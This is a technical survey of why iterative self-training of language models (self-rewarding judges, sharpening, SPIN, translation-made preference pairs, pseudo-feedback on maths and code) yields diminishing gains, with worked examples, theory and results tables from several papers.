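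Suppose the policy writes 100 answers to a question and 50 are correct. As judge, it approves 40 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 approved answers, 66.7% are correct, so the gap is 16.7 points. If a DPO loop paired approved answers with discarded ones at random, half the pairs would have a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one. One pair in twelve would have the reverse, and the rest would contain two correct or two wrong answers.

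On an easier question, 90 of the 100 answers are correct. With the same approval rates, 72 correct and 4 wrong answers pass, and accuracy rises from 90% to 94.7%. The judge is as good as before, but the gap is only 4.7 points because there was less to gain. *Mind the Gap* therefore also uses a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest possible gain. The relative gap is 33% for the harder question and 47% for the easier one. A judge that approved everything would have a gap of zero on the easier question, even though it would be right about 90% of the answers.

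Writing out the definition for a single prompt, with $u$ for the true quality of an answer, gives

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb E[w]}.$$

The covariance is zero if all the answers are equally good or if the judge's weights are unrelated to quality. A loop can therefore stop improving the model even if its judge remains just as capable.

### Which models and tasks have a gap

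*Mind the Gap* measured the gap in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, before any instruction tuning. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, where they judged each answer by writing a short justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect.

| Qwen-1.5 model | Accuracy | Gap, points | Relative gap |
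|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.02 | −0.03% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.58 | 4.5% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.36 | 8.2% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 4.07 | 14.1% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.79 | 7.8% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 3.07 | 15.3% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 3.55 | 21.8% |

The smallest model gained nothing from its own judgement, and the others gained a few points. The team reports that the relative gap grows steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute when models score answers out of 10. The trend is clear, but with that method the 7B Qwen-1.5 model had a smaller relative gap (5.5%) than the 4B model (6.9%). Two of the three instruction-tuned families the team tested did not show the trend, which matters because most self-training loops start from instruction-tuned models.

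How a model judges answers can matter as much as its size. When the 14B model judged by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", keeping its highest-rated answers lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Combining judging methods often helped. For Qwen-2 7B, three methods used separately had gaps of 4.66, 2.36 and 1.97 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 5.46 points.

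On the factual questions of Natural Questions, filtering barely improved any model's accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The team thinks this is because recognising a correct fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. However, they report this test only for the word-probability method, which was the less reliable method in mathematics.

Sudoku is the opposite case, since checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. On small 4×4 puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but most models gained nothing, because an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out.

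In further experiments, one model judged another's answers. The gap was larger when the judge was stronger and smaller when the writer was stronger, presumably because a stronger writer's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. This is a problem for later rounds of self-training, because the judge has to improve along with the policy to keep the gap from shrinking.

### How quickly the gap closes

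In repeated self-training on GSM8K, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds for four Qwen-1.5 models, ranging from 7B to 72B. On MATH, which has harder problems, this took four rounds. With the word-probability method, the 7B model's gap was almost gone after one round.

The 7B and 14B models gained more accuracy in the first round than their gap could explain. The extra gain came from learning to format answers as the benchmark's scoring required. A large first-round improvement is therefore not always evidence of good judgement.

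The speed of the decline suggests that the judges' errors were not random. In the earlier example, the judge approved 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If those rates held in every round, the odds of a correct answer would double each time, and accuracy would go from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gap would close only as the wrong answers ran out. If the judge instead approves the same wrong answer to a question every time, training makes that answer more common until few alternatives remain.

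The team's diversity measurements support this explanation. They used pass@$k$, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Over the rounds, pass@$k$ rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. The 7B model had become more reliable on many questions, but had lost correct answers that it used to find occasionally. The fall disappeared when the team replaced the model's judgements with the true labels, and returned when the 72B model acted as judge. The loss of diversity therefore came from wrong answers that the judge had approved, and not simply from training on the model's own text.

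### An equation for diminishing gains

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the whole course of such a loop in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They call the model a *solver* when it writes an answer and a *verifier* when it picks the best of several. The verifier discards answers it scored low, then picks the remaining one with the highest average log-probability per token. The model then trains only on the chosen answers.

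They measure both abilities by *uncertainty*, the negative log-probability that the model gives to an answer. The average for ordinary answers is $U_s$, and the average for the verifier's picks is $U_v$. Lower values count as better, so the gap is $G=U_s-U_v$. Their central assumption is that this gap drives both abilities, and improves the solver faster than the verifier:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha\,(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta_v\,(kG-b),\qquad \alpha>\beta_v\ge 0.$$

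Here $t$ counts training epochs, while $\alpha$, $\beta_v$, $k$ and $b$ are constants. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\beta_v$, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.) Subtracting one equation from the other gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

$$G(t)=G_\infty+(G_0-G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta_v)t},\qquad G_\infty=\frac{b}{k}.$$

The gap shrinks exponentially towards $G_\infty$, which need not be zero. The solver's uncertainty approaches its own limit at the same rate:

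$$U_{s,\infty}=U_{s,0}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta_v}\,(G_0-G_\infty).$$

Suppose the gap starts at 10 and ends at 2, and the solver improves twice as fast as the verifier. The solver's uncertainty then falls by 16 and the verifier's by 8. If the verifier had not improved, the solver's would have fallen by only 8. The closer the verifier's rate is to the solver's, the larger the total gain and the longer it takes. The equations therefore describe the "virtuous circle" that Yuan and colleagues hoped for, in which better judgement makes further gains possible. But the gains still end, because the equations assume that the solver catches up.

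To test the model, Sun and colleagues trained several small language models for ten epochs. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Its accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. They separately compared one 1-billion-parameter architecture at three stages of training. The version that had already been through reinforcement learning improved most slowly, with a fitted $\alpha$ of 16.0, compared with 146.3 for the least trained version.

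The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exponential curve can match almost any measurement that falls smoothly and levels off over ten epochs, and the training directly lowers the uncertainty of the picked answers. Lower uncertainty usually came with higher accuracy, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation between the two was about +0.17, whereas the theory requires a strongly negative one.

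The equations also predict that each epoch's gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one. Published self-rewarding runs do not clearly follow this pattern. The Llama 3 8B run from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gained 1.46, 3.45, 4.49 and 0.62 points of win rate in its four rounds, so its gains grew before they shrank. This doesn't refute the theory, because win rate is a different measure from uncertainty and the run trained on preference pairs. But it suggests that extrapolating a limit from the first few rounds is risky.

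### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked what self-training can extract from a model if it adds no information. Their answer is *sharpening*, which moves probability towards the answers to which the model itself gives the highest reward. They mostly study the simplest such reward, the log-probability of the answer under the starting model, $r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. With this reward and the starting model as reference model, the best policy under the standard objective is

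$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\beta=1$, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 66%, 24% and 11%. A second round, with the new model as both judge and reference model, gives 87%, 11% and 2%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if the most likely answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second most likely answer is correct. The order of the answers never changes, so exact sharpening can't move a correct answer above a wrong one that started with a higher probability.

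Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on how often a model's most likely answers are right. Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers per question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, but it did not always beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token at each step. In some cases the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative. In others, the method favoured short answers, which tend to have higher probability but leave out the working that leads to a correct result. A majority vote over final answers is also a form of sharpening, and it generally gave larger gains.

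The team then chose combinations that had looked promising and fine-tuned the models on their own most likely answers. Compared with greedy decoding before training, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH but by less than 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

A model can only be trained towards its likeliest answer if that answer turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty with a *coverage coefficient*,

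$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's likeliest answer. If its probability is 1 in 1,000 on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to this coefficient, up to logarithmic factors. Algorithms that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes avoid this cost.

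### The 2026 guarantees for repeated rounds

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round of sharpening. Fu and colleagues extended the theory to many rounds, where the reward in each round is the log-probability under the current policy. Their version of DPO fits the size of the reward difference between two answers, whereas the usual version learns only which answer won.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The class of models must contain the exact solution to each round's objective, and $\beta$ must be no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs per round. In every round and on every prompt, the policy must give its likeliest answer a probability of at least $c$, and that answer's log-probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the policy gives its own likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$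 or less is then at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-\frac{T-1}{2}}\right).$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, which is large when that model spreads its probability over many answers. Fu and colleagues also proved that the failure rate after a single round can be at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$ in hard cases, so a model with a large $\kappa_0$ may need far more pairs than one round provides. In the bound for many rounds, the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with $T$. They conclude that self-rewarding works because repetition overcomes a poor start.

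The problem with this conclusion is that the paper defines $c$ as the lowest confidence in any round, including the starting model's. So $1/c$ is always at least as large as $\kappa_0$, and the term that shrinks was never the larger of the two. The starting model still limits the bound through $c$, however many rounds follow. To show that its influence fades, the proof would need a separate confidence constant for the later rounds.

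The bound is also loose for long answers. Suppose a model's most likely answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. With $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is uninformative unless a round has at least about 150,000 pairs. The Self-Rewarding rounds each used fewer than 7,000 pairs, with answers longer than 100 tokens.

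Most importantly, the guarantee covers how confident the model is, not whether its answers are correct. A model that gave one wrong answer to each question with near certainty would satisfy it, and so would a collapsed model that gave the same answer to every prompt.

### Do the guarantees cover a model that grades by prompt?

These results don't cover the Self-Rewarding loop, in which the model reads an answer and writes a grade. Huang and colleagues note that such grades fit their general definition of sharpening, but they did not test them, and their guarantees for specific algorithms use log-probability. The proof by Fu and colleagues also depends on log-probability. A written grade need not follow the policy's own probabilities, so training on it can change which answers the policy is most likely to write. Training can then promote a good answer that the policy rarely writes if the judge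 is good, or a poor answer if the judge is bad.

Written grades also produce ties. In *Mind the Gap*, the most common score was 10 out of 10 for every model examined. If several answers share the top grade, the margin between the best answer and the runner-up is zero, so a proof that needs a positive reward margin would fail. Neither theory describes how training a model on answers changes its ability to grade them. Changing the policy changes a log-probability reward by definition, but any improvement in written grading is a side effect that has to be measured.

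The two rewards can push the policy in opposite directions. Log-probability tends to favour short answers, whereas answers in the Self-Rewarding loop more than doubled in length. Sun and colleagues' verifier combines written scores with probabilities and is closer to a model prompted to grade answers, but their equations describe its behaviour without explaining it.

### What the theories predict for later rounds

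| Account | What it tracks | Later rounds | Effect of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap* (experiments) | Accuracy gained by filtering | Gap near zero within two to four rounds | Larger models often start with a larger relative gap, but it closes about as fast |
| Sun and colleagues | Uncertainty | Each gain is a fixed fraction of the last | Permanently affects the limit |
| Sharpening, repeated exactly | Probability of each answer | The same answer keeps gaining | Decides which answer wins |
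| Fu and colleagues | Confidence in the likeliest answer | The bound on low confidence tightens, then levels off | Said to fade exponentially |

The clearest disagreement is over whether the starting model has a lasting effect. In Sun and colleagues' equations, it permanently affects how good the solver can become, while Fu and colleagues argue that its influence disappears. Sharpening may reconcile these views, because repeated training can make a model more confident, and its low initial confidence may then stop mattering. But if each update is exact, the most likely answer after ten rounds is still the one that was most likely at the start, so the starting model determines whether that answer is correct.

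The accounts also disagree about whether a loop can get worse. In the equations of Sun and colleagues, the solver's uncertainty can only fall or level off, and the bound from Fu and colleagues never loosens as rounds are added. Sharpening can produce a rise followed by a fall, even though the rule for judging stays the same. Suppose every question has two possible answers. On half the questions, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, and on the other half 48%. With $\beta=1$, exact sharpening changes the average accuracy as follows:

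| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 58% | 63% | 65% | 61% | 54% |

On questions where the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer, it soon gives that answer almost every time, so accuracy rises in the early rounds. On the others, the wrong answer is only slightly more likely at first, so it takes over more slowly, and accuracy falls in later rounds. With more rounds, accuracy approaches 50%, the share of questions on which the correct answer was more likely at the start. For tasks with short final answers, researchers can estimate that share before training by sampling many answers to each question and checking whether the most common one is correct.

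## Signals that training uses up

Some loops build each preference pair from two sources of unequal quality, such as the model's strongest language and a weaker one, instead of relying on a judge's scores. The model learns from the difference between the sources, but this training improves the weaker source and so shrinks the difference. Each successful round therefore leaves less for the next one to learn from, even though no judge has become worse.

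### Pairs made by translation

Most language models answer better in English than in other languages, and Yang and colleagues used this imbalance as a reward. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and 1,000 English prompts, which they put into Spanish, French, German and Russian with Google Translate. For German, one round goes like this:

1. The model answers every prompt in both languages.
2. It translates its English answer into German. For the German prompt, this translation is the chosen answer and the model's own German answer is the rejected one.
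3. It also translates an answer from a randomly picked non-English language into English. For the English prompt, the original English answer is the chosen one and this translation is the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the model on all the pairs, with an extra term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers. The next round uses the new model and the same prompts.

This works only if the better answer is still better after translation. To check this, the team had GPT-4 give answers to 100 prompts a score out of 10, then compare 100 pairs in each language. They also measured Italian and Japanese, but did not train on them.

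| Language | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.60 | 8.03 | 0.72 |
| Spanish | 9.32 | 8.34 | 0.57 |
| Italian | 8.72 | 6.66 | 0.57 |
| French | 9.17 | 6.43 | 0.60 |
| German | 8.96 | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 7.75 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Japanese | 7.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The signal was strongest in the languages the model handled worst. In Russian and Japanese, part of the signal came from the model replying in the wrong language, a fault that training can fix quickly.

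The team then trained for two rounds and measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on a multilingual version of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

| Win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.90% | 30.11% | 34.09% |
| Spanish | 18.08% | 21.82% | 21.21% |
| French | 14.18% | 17.51% | 20.34% |
| German | 8.65% | 16.87% | 16.02% |
| Russian | 7.81% | 18.01% | 19.25% |
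| Average | 14.72% | 20.86% | 22.18% |

The average rose by 6.14 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Russian and German, which had the strongest signals among the non-English training languages, gained the most in the first round. All of the second round's gain came from English and French, since the other three languages together lost a little.

The drops in Spanish and German win rates are too small to count as degradation. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. When GPT-4 compared the two rounds' answers directly, it preferred the second round's in every language. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the German win rate rose slightly in the second round, while the Spanish rate still fell by 0.6 points.

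### Did the language gap run out?

Yang and colleagues think the gains slowed because the model's performance evened out across languages, which weakened the labels. They remeasured pair accuracy at the start of each round. Accuracy for German and Russian fell towards the low group, defined by a threshold of 0.60, while Spanish and French fluctuated but stayed there. Japanese fell sharply as the model stopped replying in the wrong language. Italian rose, and English stayed in the high group.

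These measurements are too noisy to support firm conclusions about single languages. An accuracy of 0.57 on 100 pairs is not clearly above chance, and a fall in German from 0.70 to 0.60 would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The three weakest languages have a combined accuracy of 0.58 on 300 pairs, which is above chance if the pairs are independent. But pairs in different languages may share prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Chinese improved in both rounds without any training pairs, so Spanish may also have improved without good Spanish labels.

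GPT-4 measured both the pair accuracies and the win rates, so any bias it has could affect both. The team's mathematics experiment avoids this problem by counting correct answers. The team used MGSM, a set of 250 school problems in each of several languages, and built pairs only from problems that the model had solved in English. Average accuracy in the five training languages rose from 51.5% to 61.8%, then only to 63.2%, so GPT-4's bias alone does not explain the slowdown.

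If the language gap was running out, English's lead over the other languages should have kept shrinking. The published scores allow a rough check.

| English's lead over the average of the other four, in points | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Win rate, judged by GPT-4o | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Accuracy on MGSM | 23 | 12 | 11 |

On two of the three measures, the lead halved in the first round, which fits the team's explanation. But it hardly changed in the second round, and the gains slowed while there was still a considerable gap between the languages.

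The quality lost in translation may explain why. Suppose the model's English answer is better than its Spanish answer by $g$, and translating an answer lowers its quality by $c$. In the English pair, the rejected answer is translated, so the chosen answer is better by $g+c$. In the Spanish pair, the chosen answer is translated, so it is better by only $g-c$. The Spanish labels therefore stop being useful when $g$ falls to $c$, and below that point the chosen answer is the worse one. In the English pair, the chosen answer is still better by $c$ even when the model writes both languages equally well.

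This would explain why pair accuracy stayed high in English and why English kept improving. The team also credits the rejected answers for the improvement. When they fine-tuned the model on translated English answers without rejected ones, its English win rate fell from 24.90% to 21.88%. But high pair accuracy in English can be misleading. If translated answers lose mainly because they sound translated, the model learns to avoid a fault that its own English answers rarely have.

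Results for Swahili also suggest that a large difference between languages is of little use if the model cannot translate good answers from one to the other. Llama 3 was very weak in Swahili, so it had plenty to learn, yet two rounds of training raised its win rate only from 1.01% to 2.07%. Replacing the model's own translations with Google's raised the final figure to 3.45%.

### Stronger and weaker starting models

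The team repeated the experiment with Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o judged the Llama 2 runs, so the fair comparison is with the Llama 3 results that GPT-4o also judged.

| Average win rate | Evaluator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | 14.72% | 20.86% | 22.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | GPT-4 | 16.01% | 20.39% | 21.85% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 19.84% | 31.00% | 32.00% |
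| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o | 3.38% | 5.28% | 7.19% |

Qwen2 rarely replies in the wrong language, but its gains still slowed from 4.38 points to 1.46. So fixing wrong-language replies in the first round can't be the whole reason for the slowdown.

Llama 2 gained 1.90 points in the first round and 1.91 in the second. Its English lead was still about 10 points after both rounds, close to where it began, so its signal had probably not weakened much. This is some of the best evidence for the team's explanation. However, win rates close to zero are hard to interpret, because a steady improvement in quality can raise them slowly at first and faster later. English also stalled in this run, gaining 3.02 points and then 0.24, so English does not always keep improving. With only two rounds per model, none of these runs shows where the gains would end.

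### SPIN and its fixed point

SPIN uses up its signal in a similar way. Its training pairs always mark a dataset's answer as better than the model's own, and its loss shows exactly where learning stops. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a logistic loss, so its training step is the same as in DPO, with a constant $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

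Let $p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the dataset and $\pi_t(y\mid x)$ its probability under the current model. At the start of a round every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the expected push on the parameters is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb E_x\sum_y\big[p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi_t(y\mid x)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Training raises the probability of answers that are more common in the dataset than in the model's output, and lowers the probability of those that are less common. If the two distributions match, these differences are zero, and so is the training signal.

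If the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, the model can't reduce its average loss by changing. The difference between the answers' implicit rewards averages zero, whatever the new parameters are. Because the loss is a convex function of that difference, its average can't be lower than its value at zero, $\log 2$, which the unchanged model already achieves. Chen and colleagues proved that the unchanged model is optimal in this case for any convex, decreasing loss that slopes downwards at zero. They also proved that if the distributions differ, some value of $\lambda$ allows the loss to be reduced further.

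For the logistic loss, they derived where an exact round of training ends up, assuming the model can represent the result:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the dataset favours one 80% of the time while the model gives it a 50% probability. With $\lambda=2$, successive rounds raise that probability to 67%, 74%, 77% and 79%. Each round closes half the remaining gap in log-odds, so the gains shrink even though the labels always come from the same dataset.

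Under this formula, a loop could also become unstable if $\lambda$ is below 0.5. Each round multiplies the distance in log-odds by $1-1/\lambda$, which is then less than −1, so exact training overshoots by more each time. With $\lambda=0.25$, the model in the example would give the favoured answer 99.6% of the time after one round and almost 0% after two. Real training usually stops well short of the exact solution, which makes such swings less likely, but the risk is still a good reason to raise $\lambda$ as the model approaches the dataset, as Chen and colleagues advise.

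### What happened when SPIN ran for several rounds

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat, and used 50,000 of the same prompts for SPIN. They describe the chosen answers as human data, but OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues. The average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two only about 1 point combined. Training longer on the first round's pairs did not match running a second round with newly generated rejected answers.

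The plateau fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the model had matched its dataset. Limited training time, or a model too small to imitate every answer, would also produce a plateau. The theory does establish a limit on what SPIN aims for. The authors acknowledge that a fixed target puts a ceiling on performance, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by treating SPIN as a form of imitation learning.

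In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds, starting from the pretrained Mistral 7B, and compared it with their own method. The averages below cover ten benchmarks.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, average | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPIN, GSM8K | 37.68 | 38.29 | 32.85 | 40.26 | 34.87 | 34.70 |
| SPACE, average | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

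SPIN's score peaked in the third round and then fell by 0.76 points. About three-quarters of that drop came from GSM8K, where scores had been swinging by several points since the second round. The drop looks more like a result of unstable math scores than a general decline.

*SPACE* argues that when the two answers in a pair are identical, SPIN's loss is constant and every set of parameters is equally good. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) gives the same explanation. But a constant loss has no gradient, so it explains stagnation better than decline. Decline more likely comes from pairs whose answers still differ but are equally good on average, because their nearly random labels still update the model.

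SPACE trains the model to classify each answer separately as coming from the dataset or from the model. If the same answer appears on both sides, the two terms keep its probability steady, whereas the answer cancels out of SPIN's loss. This should make the model more stable once it resembles the dataset. SPACE still can't improve the model beyond the dataset, because its gradient also contains the difference between the two distributions and disappears when they match. Its gains also shrank, from 1.76 points in the first round to 0.40 in the fifth.

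### Running out of useful problems

In mathematics and programming, a loop can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. The signal then depends on the model sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $N$ independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one solution of each kind is

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance of solving the problem | 50% | 80% or 20% | 95% or 5% | 99% or 1% |
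|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable pair from 10 attempts | 99.8% | 89% | 40% | 10% |

As the model improves, it nearly always solves problems that it used to solve half the time, and those problems stop producing preference pairs. Problems that it never solves don't produce pairs either, so they can't help it improve. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* suggests this as one reason iterative DPO levels off. The paper presents it as a belief and does not test it separately.

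The explanation needs a small correction for loops that use majority-vote rewards, as this one did after an initial round with GPT-4o's answers. Majority voting measures only whether the model's attempts agree. If the model gives several different answers to a problem, all wrong, the most common one is labeled as the chosen answer. Hard problems can therefore stay in the training data with bad labels, while problems on which all attempts agree drop out, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

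The paper also suggests that the labels stop improving, so a shortage of useful problems may have been only part of the cause. In its programming experiments, the expected outputs for test cases came from the model's own solutions. The share of test cases that agreed with a known correct program was 62.7% in the first round and 66.8% in both the second and third.

A loop that needs mixed results to build pairs runs out of pairs when the mixed results run out, so a fall in the number of usable pairs per round gives a clear warning. The translation loop and SPIN give no such warning, because they can build a pair from every prompt even after the two responses no longer differ in quality.

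### Fresh problems as a remedy

An obvious remedy is to use new problems in every round. *Pseudo Feedback* did this with Llama 3.1 8B, splitting about 790,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection into five parts. It also trained Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model, on the same 300,000 problems in every round. Both runs below begin after an initial round that used GPT-4o's answers.

| Accuracy on MATH | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
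|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, new problems | 55.0% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Mathstral 7B, same problems | 66.7% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | – | – |

Llama kept improving for all five rounds, while Mathstral stopped after two. This is encouraging, but the comparison isn't controlled because the models and problem sets were different and some training settings changed between rounds. Llama also started more than 11 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Even with new problems, its gains on MATH fell from 0.9 points in the first round to 0.4 in each of the last three.

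Mathstral did not improve when the team tried NuminaMath with it. The team notes that the model had already been trained on that collection, so it had already seen the problems that were new to the loop. Mathstral was still learning from repeated problems in the second round. On 1,580 difficult MATH problems that the earlier fine-tuned model had got wrong even with a majority vote, its accuracy rose from 23.6% to 24.6% and then 26.7%.

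New problems also have to resemble the tasks that matter. In the programming experiments, the team added a new collection of problems in each of two further rounds. Accuracy on APPS, a set of programming problems, rose from 17.4% to 18.0% and then 19.1%. On HumanEval, a smaller set of short coding tasks, it rose from 73.2% to 79.3%, then fell to 73.8%. The last collection contained only problems whose solutions read input and print output. The team suspects that this difference in format caused the drop, but warns that results on such a small test are unstable.

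Adding more problems of the same difficulty also has limits. If a model has improved at a kind of problem in general, rather than just memorising the old examples, it will solve unseen ones just as reliably. A smaller share of the new problems will then produce preference pairs, so each round needs more problems to get the same number of pairs. Raising that share requires harder problems that the model can still solve occasionally.

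## When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

In the Self-Rewarding loop, the current policy writes both answers in every pair. If training improves its weak answers along with its strong ones, the worst of several samples may become nearly as good as the best, leaving little difference in quality for the judge to detect.

Wang and colleagues observed this in four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model not involved in the training, score the chosen and rejected answers from every round, so that changes in the policy's own grading could not distort the comparison. The gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine. Over the same rounds, the cosine similarity between the model's last-layer representations of the two answers also rose.

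### The argument for a vanishing gradient

The team argues that this convergence removes the direction factor from the DPO gradient:

1. A capable model often writes two answers that differ in wording but mean the same. Discarding identical answers does not remove such paraphrases.
2. A trained network represents texts with similar meanings by nearby vectors. Call these vectors $h_w$ for the chosen answer and $h_l$ for the rejected one.
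3. If the gradient of an answer's log-probability changes smoothly as its vector moves, nearby vectors have similar gradients. The mean value theorem then gives

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|\;\le\; C_{h_w,h_l}\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $C_{h_w,h_l}$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the straight line between the two vectors.

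4. The weight in the DPO gradient never exceeds 1, so the whole update shrinks to zero as the distance does.

The intuition is sound, but the bound is weaker than it looks because the constant $C_{h_w,h_l}$ depends on the pair and on the current parameters. The proof shows that the constant is finite for each pair, but not that a single value covers every pair and every round. If the distance halves while the constant doubles, the bound stays the same. The proof also treats answers as points in a continuous space, whereas text is discrete. A right and a wrong solution to a maths problem can differ in one digit and have almost the same representation.

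Vectors with high cosine similarity are also farther apart than one might expect. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. If the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the distance falls only from 1 to 0.32.

Wang and colleagues add that the weight approaches 0.5 when the two answers are alike. Every DPO round starts at a weight of 0.5, so this value does not indicate that the signal is fading.

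The optimiser matters too. The paper does not name the one it used, but many teams train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. Leaving out some details, its update is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the gradients, $v$ a running average of their squares and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. If every gradient in a round is nine times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ are both nine times smaller and the update hardly changes. A small gradient alone would therefore not stop the training.

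AdamW cannot restore a lost signal, though. When the answers in most pairs are about equally good, its rescaling enlarges the noise from near-random labels along with any remaining signal, so less and less of the policy's movement is towards better answers. It is more useful to measure how consistently the pairs favour better answers, which the length of the gradient does not show.

### Slowing, with little sign of collapse

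The team ran self-rewarding on five models. Their AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, without length control, show no collapse.

| Self-rewarding, win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.86% | 3.85% | 2.86% | 2.73% | 3.42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.96% | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.80% | 22.92% | 28.20% | 29.88% | 32.91% |
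| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.70% | 12.92% | 15.53% | 15.65% | 18.14% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.45% | 15.09% | 17.70% | 24.10% | 27.58% |

Four of the five models had their highest win rate in the last round. The 3B model barely improved at any point, so it had no early gains to lose.

Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.03 points in the first round and 2.61 in the fourth. If gains were proportional to the score gap, a ninefold fall in the gap would have left a fourth-round gain of about 0.6 points. The fourth round also added more than the third in the 8B, 70B and Qwen runs, which would not be expected if the signal were steadily vanishing.

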